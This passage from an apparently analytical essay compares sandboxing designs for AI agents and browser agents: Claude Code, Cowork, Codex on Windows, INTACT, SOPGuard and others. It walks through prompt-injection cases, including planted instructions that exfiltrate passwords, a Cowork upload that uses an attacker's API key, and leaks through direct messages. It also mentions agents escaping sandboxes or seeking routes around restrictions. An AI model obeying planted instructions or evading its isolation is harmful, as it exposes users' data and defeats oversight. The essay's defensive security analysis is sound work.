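NVIDIA points out that the operating system has to enforce these limits because the agent's own software can't control the other programs its commands start. The sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. In the earlier example, the planted command could still read .env, but the upload would fail unless Ana approved the address. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) adds that an agent free to change any file could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

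Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Its typical user can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic built it around a local virtual machine:

1. The user chooses a folder and may let the agent read it, change it, or change it without deleting anything.
2. Cowork starts a virtual machine with its own copy of Linux and connects the chosen folder.
3. The agent's code runs in the virtual machine and cannot see the user's other files. The user's passwords stay outside.
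4. The code can contact only approved addresses, although data can still leave through one of those.

| | Temporary container | Operating-system sandbox | Local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Files it can read | Those in the container | Most of the user's files | The chosen folder and the agent's settings |
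| User files it can change | None, only uploaded copies | Those in the project folder | Those in the chosen folder, if the user allows it |
| What the user does | Uploads files | Approves new addresses and exceptions | Chooses a folder |

### What an 84 percent reduction measures

When Anthropic introduced the operating-system sandbox, it reported that the feature had cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use.

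This is good evidence of fewer interruptions for Anthropic's employees. It doesn't show how much time they saved, how many attacks the sandbox stopped, or how much work the sandbox took to set up. Because Anthropic makes the sandbox, its employees can get faults fixed more easily than customers can. Other companies' projects may need more exceptions.

Fewer prompts might also make people read the remaining ones more carefully. If a session had 10 prompts instead of 60, all of them would fall in the early period, when the testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands. That rate still lets most dangerous commands through, so most of the protection has to come from the isolation boundary.

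The reduction also applies only to people who use the sandbox, which is off by default in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, and it runs on Windows only through the Windows Subsystem for Linux. If a program the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless someone has changed a setting.

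### OpenAI's sandbox for Windows

OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox by default. Codex could use existing tools for this on macOS and Linux, but Windows had nothing suitable. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even to read a file, or give Codex full access.

Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, first considered the isolation features built into Windows. AppContainer suits an app whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may use any tool a programmer has installed. Windows Sandbox lacks the user's project and tools, and it isn't available in the Home edition of Windows.

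OpenAI's first prototype could run without administrator rights. It controlled which files a command could change, but it limited internet access mainly by giving common tools a proxy address that didn't work. A program could ignore that address and connect directly. Windows Firewall could block connections reliably, but it could not distinguish the agent's commands from other programs running under the same user account.

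The current version therefore creates two new user accounts for the agent's commands, and the firewall blocks internet access for one of them. Android similarly gives each app its own user ID. Unlike a phone app, the agent needs to read the user's existing files, so the setup program also lets the new accounts read common folders.

OpenAI's engineers did most of the work, but the setup requires administrator rights, so an employee without them will need help from the company's IT department.

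### Failures and workarounds

The first version of Cowork ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the product was unusable and the agent couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user outside the machine and kept running the agent's code inside, an arrangement it considers nearly as secure.

Anthropic also moved the local programs that connect the agent to other software, such as databases, out of the virtual machine. Updates to the virtual machine could break these connectors, and some had to reach programs running outside it. The connectors now work more reliably, but the virtual machine no longer confines them. Administrators decide which connectors employees may use.

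Companies also found that the security software they use to detect attacks on employees' computers could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve a log of events afterward, but this is not live monitoring. A company that has to monitor all its computers therefore loses some visibility in exchange for the isolation.

Administrators can require Claude Code's built-in sandbox through central settings. For administrators who want employees to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, Anthropic recommends using other software to block installations outside it. Someone also has to build the container. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three existing agents in containers with few changes to the agents, but still had to install drivers and container software, write configuration files, and use fixed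 network addresses for some services because their names didn't work.

Programmers are inconvenienced when their tools fail in a sandbox. Claude Code lets them run a tool such as Docker, which runs containers, outside the sandbox, but its commands then have the user's full access. One user of the AI code editor Cursor, sergey-ltk, stopped using its sandbox altogether, complaining in *Deep dive on sandbox* that blocked commands confused the model and always ended in an approval request anyway. A Cursor employee replied that the sandbox limits the damage when the model makes a mistake. The problem is plausible, but one complaint can't show how common it is.

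*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) gives a more detailed account. Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. The compiler has to read certain confidential files to build the program, but the agent must not see them, so Roy ran the agent in a container and added a list of forbidden commands.

Over seven weeks, Claude Code refused 64 requests. In 54 of them, the agent had combined several commands in one line, and only one part broke a rule. For example, if the agent tried to delete an old build, configure a new one and compile it, the rule against deleting would also block the other two steps. Most refusals had nothing to do with the confidential files. Roy warns that the counts don't give a general refusal rate.

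The list grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. Its four revisions added 118, 13, 4 and 0 new command names, so the work was decreasing. But the rules still couldn't do what Roy wanted, because the agent can start the compiler in a mode that prints a confidential file. Both the list and the sandbox can specify a file's location, but neither can distinguish the compiler reading a file from the agent reading it.

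### The account so far

The five entries for agent isolation on a user's own computer are:

| Entry | Isolation of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Cost before | Approving nearly every command that could change something |
| Bearer before | End users, mostly programmers |
| What changed | The operating system or a virtual machine limits what commands can reach, so most run without a prompt |
| Residual cost and its bearer | Exceptions and tools that fail, for programmers; settings, connectors and lost monitoring, for administrators; building and repairing the boundary, for vendors |
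| Security actually gained | A planted command can't change files outside the permitted folders or contact an unapproved address |

The fifth entry has the weakest evidence. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would reliably stop such an attack, because the instruction came from the user and looked like ordinary work. That reasoning is sound, but running the same prompt with and without the sandbox would have tested it directly.

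### How often people turn isolation off

The closest published figures measure how often users skip approvals, not how often they disable sandboxes. Anthropic reports that in 2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Sixty-two percent of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Many had also written rules that let the agent run any Python program without asking, which is nearly the same as allowing every command.

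These figures show that people often avoid prompts, but some of them may be working inside a container, where Anthropic recommends the bypass mode, while others may have no isolation. Because Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, a more useful measure would be how many people turn it on and how many keep it on after a month.

Some people may avoid using a sandbox because they can't tell what it does. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, complained that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Willison praised Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes as an exception.

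### Applying the three conditions

The condition that one rule suits nearly everyone holds well for file changes. Claude Code's sandbox and Codex let an agent change files in the project folder by default and restrict changes elsewhere. The code editor Zed has a similar default but also protects the folder that records the project's history, because an agent could plant commands there that later run outside the sandbox. Users already choose a project folder when they start work, so they don't have to write a policy. Yee's file picker similarly treated the user's choice of a file as permission to open it.

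An agent rarely needs to change files outside the project, because most programming work stays within it. Reading is harder to restrict. Alpert (2025) notes in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* that there is no good way to give an agent everything on a computer except passwords, bank accounts and other secrets. Claude Code and Codex instead let commands read most files but block network access, so their protection against data theft depends on that block.

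No single list of allowed network addresses suits every project. One project downloads code from a public library, another tests a company's cloud service, and a third needs a database on the same computer. Blocking all connections is a good default, but each project needs its own exceptions, and every exception gives an attacker another possible way out.

Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for the engineering, as OpenAI did on Windows. They control their agents but not the operating system or the tools that programmers use. Apple could require every iPhone app to work within its sandbox, but Anthropic can't require Docker to work within Claude Code's sandbox.

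Limiting which files an agent's code can change closely resembles the security measures that became nearly unnoticeable, especially Android's private directories. Most of the remaining work is engineering, such as making the sandbox start reliably and turning it on by default. The sandbox still needs exceptions for network access and local tools, as SELinux does on desktop Linux. Temporary containers avoid most of these exceptions because the agent works only on uploaded files, but for the same reason they don't suit work that depends on the programs and data on a user's own computer.

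## Where AI agents differ from the software isolated before

A coding agent can do most of its work in one project folder, but people also want agents to run errands that involve several accounts. Lawrence (2025), in *AI Injection Attacks*, gives the example of reserving a restaurant table, ordering flowers and emailing the user's wife a calendar reminder. An agent in a strict sandbox can't do this because it lacks the user's data and logins. Agents like this differ from most software that engineers have isolated before, though some of the differences make them easier to isolate.

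### Booking a trip

Suppose Ana is going to speak at a conference in Lisbon and asks an agent in her browser to book a hotel. She is already signed in to her mail and calendar. Information crosses a boundary seven times:

| Step | Crossing | What Ana needs to cross | What an attacker might send across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invitation | Mail to agent | City and dates | Instructions hidden in another email |
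| Check her free days | Calendar to agent | When she has to be home | Instructions in a stranger's meeting request |
| Search for rooms | Agent to hotel website | City, dates, number of guests | The text of her emails |
| Compare offers | Hotel website to agent | Prices and reviews | Instructions hidden in a review |
| Book a room | Agent to hotel website | Name and card number | Her card number, to a fake hotel |
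| Record the booking | Agent to calendar | Address and times | A link to a phishing page |
| Tell the organizer | Agent to mail | Arrival time | Her private emails, to the attacker |

Ana could do all this herself, because the same-origin policy restricts scripts, not people. The agent spares her the effort by working across websites for her, so a boundary that blocked this would also block the task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) starts from the premise that agents must work across websites.

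However, each crossing can be narrow. A search form with two dates in the coming year and one to four guests has about 533,000 possible entries (365 × 365 × 4), so an attacker could leak about 19 bits per search, which is less than three characters of an email. A free-text box for special requests could hold a whole paragraph. A designer could let the agent fill in dates freely and check only the free text, much as a photo picker gives an app one picture instead of the whole library. The designer would also have to limit the number of searches, or the attacker could leak an email a few characters at a time.

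### Instructions and data in the same text

A photo app runs the instructions its programmers wrote, and a stranger's photo can add instructions only by exploiting a bug. An attacker can add instructions to an agent without a bug, because Ana's request, her emails and the hotel reviews all reach the model as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by sending the command and the data separately. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's view that prompt injection may never have such a complete remedy.

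*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem on Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time. The user asked Operator to summarize a travel website and to handle the job "end-to-end" during a coffee break. Text planted on the website got Operator to post a silly comment from the user's account.

Models have become harder to fool since then. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1 percent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 percent of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. If a million agents read the same planted review, about 1,000 attacks would succeed even at the lower rate.

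Software that scans pages for planted instructions has the opposite weakness. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five such detectors. One missed at most 1 percent of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6 and 44 percent of the clean ones, depending on the website. Users would soon learn to ignore its warnings, as they did with certificate warnings.

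Engineers have dealt with mixed instructions and data before. Lawrence points out that ordinary computers keep both in the same memory and that web pages mix text with scripts. Chrome's engineers assumed that Spectre attacks would succeed and limited what an attack could reach. A designer can likewise assume that an attacker will get the model to follow malicious instructions, and limit what the model can reach.

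In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) built an experimental system called INTACT on that assumption. INTACT shows the model one element of a page at a time, such as a link or a text box, and lets it act only on that element. A hotel review that urges the agent to click a certain link has no effect, because the model can't click the link while it is reading the review.

Iqbal planted attacks in copies of 1,091 real web pages and told the model to obey them. An agent that read whole pages followed 73.1 percent of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8 percent led the model to propose a harmful step, which the user would have had to approve before it happened. INTACT lost some function on 3.7 percent of tasks, as assessed by a second model call. It also can't compare values in different elements, so it couldn't find the cheapest of three rooms for Ana.

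In Anthropic's phishing test, an employee gave Claude instructions in which an attacker had hidden a theft among ordinary setup steps. The attack succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. Separating instructions from data would not have helped, because the instructions came from the employee. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have carried them out too. But employees who follow such steps themselves might notice the odd one, while if an agent follows them, the employees may never read that step.

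### Whose text is whose

Site isolation could use web addresses to decide what to keep apart. Agents need a finer boundary, because a single website can hold text by thousands of people. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes sending a user a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked an agent to summarize the latest message, the agent followed the instructions in it and gave away the names of the user's contacts. Ana's inbox has the same weakness, since anyone can write to her.

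Web addresses also don't reliably show who supplied each part of a page. Many websites load scripts from other companies, and the browser treats whatever these scripts write into the page as the website's own. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that the browser attributed 58.7 percent of third-party elements to the website itself. INTACT recovers much of the missing information by recording which script created each element, but it can't distinguish messages from different people when Instagram itself delivers them.

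Ownership becomes harder to trace once the agent has read the text. If the agent writes "arriving Tuesday, leaving Friday", the dates may come from the invitation, the calendar or both. SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues added to an open-source browser, labels everything the agent reads with the website it came from. When the agent writes something new, the model decides which sources it used, and the new text inherits their labels. If the agent tries to enter labeled text on a different website, the browser asks the user first.

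SOPGuard lets the model choose the labels for new text. Labeling the text with every website the agent had visited would have been simpler but would have caused many false alarms. SOPGuard reduced forbidden transfers to zero on the researchers' benchmark, slowed the agent by 2 to 6 percent and made no detectable difference to how many tasks the agent completed.

Those results don't count the effort of answering the warnings. Ana would see about three of them while booking her trip, when the agent searches for rooms, updates her calendar and emails the organizer. The warning Wang and colleagues describe names the two websites involved, so an attacker stealing her emails through the hotel's special-requests box could trigger the same warning as a harmless transfer of dates. An attacker could also try to make the model choose the wrong labels.

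Even a network address can be the wrong unit. Someone outside Anthropic reported the following attack on Claude Cowork:

1. A malicious file ends up in the folder that the user shares with Cowork. It contains hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. The agent follows the instructions and reads other files in the folder.
3. It uploads them to Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
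4. The program that checks network connections allows the upload, because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work at all.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

The sandbox worked as designed, but its rule limited which company the agent could contact, not whose account it could use. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything anyone can do there. It added a program inside the virtual machine that lets requests reach Anthropic only if they carry that session's credential. Users didn't have to do anything extra. Anthropic could make this change easily because it controls both Cowork and the storage service. For another company's service, it would need to know how that company identifies accounts.

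### A different policy for every task

Android can give a flashlight app the same access every day, but the access Ana's agent needs changes with the task. It needs her mail and a hotel website today, her bank statements when it helps with her taxes, and none of these when it looks up a recipe. Shapira and colleagues warn that least privilege is difficult to set for such work, because tight limits stop complex tasks and loose ones let attacks through. If Ana had to set the limits herself, she would be dividing her work into compartments as Qubes users do, but several times a day.

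Her request already implies part of the policy, though. By asking for a hotel near her conference, she has indicated that the agent needs her mail, her calendar and a hotel website, much as choosing a photo gives an app permission to read it. Chrome's design uses this by having a separate model decide which websites are relevant to the task. That model never sees the content of web pages, so a planted review can't influence it directly. The design distinguishes websites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type, although the first version used a single list for both. Parker gives no figures for how often the model chooses wrongly, and Chrome still tries to ask the user before the agent pays for something or sends a message.

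*ceLLMate* (2025), another proposal, relies on programmers to write policies for their own websites. Its software selects the ones that fit the user's task. Content Security Policy also depended on each website's programmers, and most of them wrote policies that gave little protection. But policies for a few large mail, calendar and travel websites might cover much of what Ana needs.

### What makes agents easier to isolate

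Agents are new, so vendors can change them without breaking decades of software. Outsiders reported that a malicious project could make Claude Code run commands before the user agreed to trust the project's folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read a project's settings only after the user agrees. The websites and tools that agents use are much older, but they don't always have to change either. INTACT, for example, runs on an unmodified browser and needs no cooperation from websites.

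A few companies make the most widely used agents, and they can send nearly all their customers a new isolation boundary in an automatic update. Browser vendors could do the same with site isolation. Java's maintainers lacked this advantage because thousands of programmers would each have had to write a policy.

Disposable machines also suit agents better than people. Someone who opens a disposable qube has to wait for it to start and loses their usual settings, whereas an agent can start every session in a fresh container, as Anthropic's chat website does. Anthropic reports that mature, standard tools such as virtual machines have held up in its products, and that the failures were in newer code its engineers wrote around them. But disposal protects less when an agent keeps a memory between sessions, because an attacker's instruction saved there is loaded again every time the agent starts.

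Agents don't get tired of being refused. A person who keeps running into the same restriction will try to turn it off, but an agent can try another permitted route. Chrome's agent, for example, makes a new plan when a check rejects its first one. INTACT relies on this persistence by having the agent read a web page one element at a time, which no person would put up with. It called the model a median of 55 times per task, compared with once for the ordinary agent, but each task cost only about a quarter of a cent more. Users do wait longer, because planning took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5, although Iqbal estimates that making calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5. A capable agent may also keep looking for ways around a restriction.

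Models can also draft policies, a job that was too hard for most Java programmers. Ana's sales program needed a fourth permission that was easy to miss, and a model could find it by reading the code and running the program until nothing failed. For an errand such as the Lisbon trip, a model could draft the policy from Ana's request before it reads anything an attacker might have written.

There is little evidence yet on how good such policies would be. The closest comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested whether models can keep track of sources. The two stronger models produced lists of source websites that overlapped with the correct lists by at least 95.5 percent on average, even with ten websites involved. But mistaken permissions can go unnoticed for years, so someone still has to check the drafts.

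### The operating-system analogy

Operating systems have protected themselves from careless and deceived users for decades. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) argues that agents can reuse many of the same defenses. It compares the model to an untrusted user, the program that runs the model to the kernel, and the text the model is working with to a computer's memory. On this view, an agent should stay secure no matter what its model writes.

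They tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents that people run on their own machines. The best known, OpenClaw, appeared in November 2025 and doesn't use a sandbox by default. All 16 attacks worked against it. The other three agents had at least a partial sandbox, and their results show which defenses carry over:

| Kind of attack | Successful attacks on the three agents with sandboxes |
|---|---|
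| Reaching protected parts of the system, such as the agent's own code or stored passwords | 2 of 15 |
| Reaching another user's data, another tool's files or the agent's memory | 11 of 13 |

The difference is large, even though the table leaves out attacks that did not apply to a particular agent and an attack counts as successful if it worked once in three tries. Ordinary sandboxing worked well where developers used it, and most of the damage came from users and tools sharing the same text and files.

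Pirch and colleagues think developers could give each tool a fresh context containing only the data it needs, but found no agent that did. They also acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to separate instructions from data in a model's text.

A rule that no incoming message may change the agent's own code suits everyone and never requires anything to cross the boundary, so, judging by the three conditions from the earlier cases, its inconvenience can largely disappear. Separating the context of each tool is less promising for trips like Ana's, because the tools have to exchange information. Platform owners also exert little pressure in the market for add-on "skills", where marketplaces offer more than a million by outside authors. Pirch and colleagues suggest that skills request permissions as phone apps do, but they expect users to tire of the prompts, as they did on phones.

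### Extending the browser's rule

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The websites an agent may contact would depend on how many origins have supplied text to the current chat. If none have, the agent may contact any website. If one has, the agent may contact only that origin. If several have, it may contact none, because nobody can tell which text influenced the model.

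This rule is the same for everyone, and browser vendors could enforce it without asking users anything. It would work well for summarizing an article or filling in a form on one website. But Ana's agent would have to stop after reading her mail and calendar, before it could search for a room. The rule would also only partly stop the Instagram attack, because the agent could still send her contacts' names to the attacker in an Instagram message, though not to an outside address. The proposal therefore meets the conditions about rules and platform owners, but for the tasks that make agents most useful, it fails the condition about crossings.

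Browser vendors have not agreed on any such rule. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with built-in agents early in the year and found widely differing designs. In the least restrictive ones, the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They used ChatGPT Atlas to steal data from another website, and three other products met the conditions for the same attack. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer but could do less.

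Shapira and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between security and usability in designs like Operator's, which asked for confirmation before many sensitive actions. The confirmations made Operator less useful to people who wanted to leave it unattended, and attacks still got past them. This is good evidence that confirmation prompts involve such a trade-off, but weaker evidence that every possible design does. They themselves propose adding a second model that sees only the user's task and the next action, which would take extra time but no effort from the user.

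Later systems also give reason to doubt that the trade-off is fundamental. INTACT would have asked for approval on only 112 of 1,091 harmless tasks, and 58 of those 112 involved cookie or consent dialogs. The trade-off looks harder to avoid for errands like the Lisbon trip, which in most current designs don't meet the conditions about one rule and narrow crossings.

Nottingham (2026), in *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, is more concerned with who writes the rules. A browser acts for its user under standards that vendors and websites negotiate in public, so everyone gets the same terms, and people who dislike how their browser behaves can switch to another. Agents have no comparable standard for what they may do with a user's data or a website's. Nottingham objects to relying on isolation because "sandboxing isn't bargaining." If every agent can ask for broad permissions, agents will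 pester people until they give in.

The historical cases largely support Nottingham. Chrome could isolate websites without a new policy because web standards already specified what could cross between them, and Apple and Google needed a shared standard before iPhones and Android phones could exchange encrypted messages. Phones are a partial counterexample, since Apple and Google each imposed rules on their own platforms and made app isolation nearly effortless. Nottingham complains that on phones a single company decides everything in private, but this is a problem of accountability more than convenience.

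Standards take years, and vendors are reluctant to set fixed limits on agents while still learning what agents can do. Nottingham expects agents to thrive sooner inside companies, where contracts already govern how each party may use the other's data. A company can also choose the mail, calendar and travel services its employees use and write one policy for all of them, much as SecureDrop's developers did for newsrooms.
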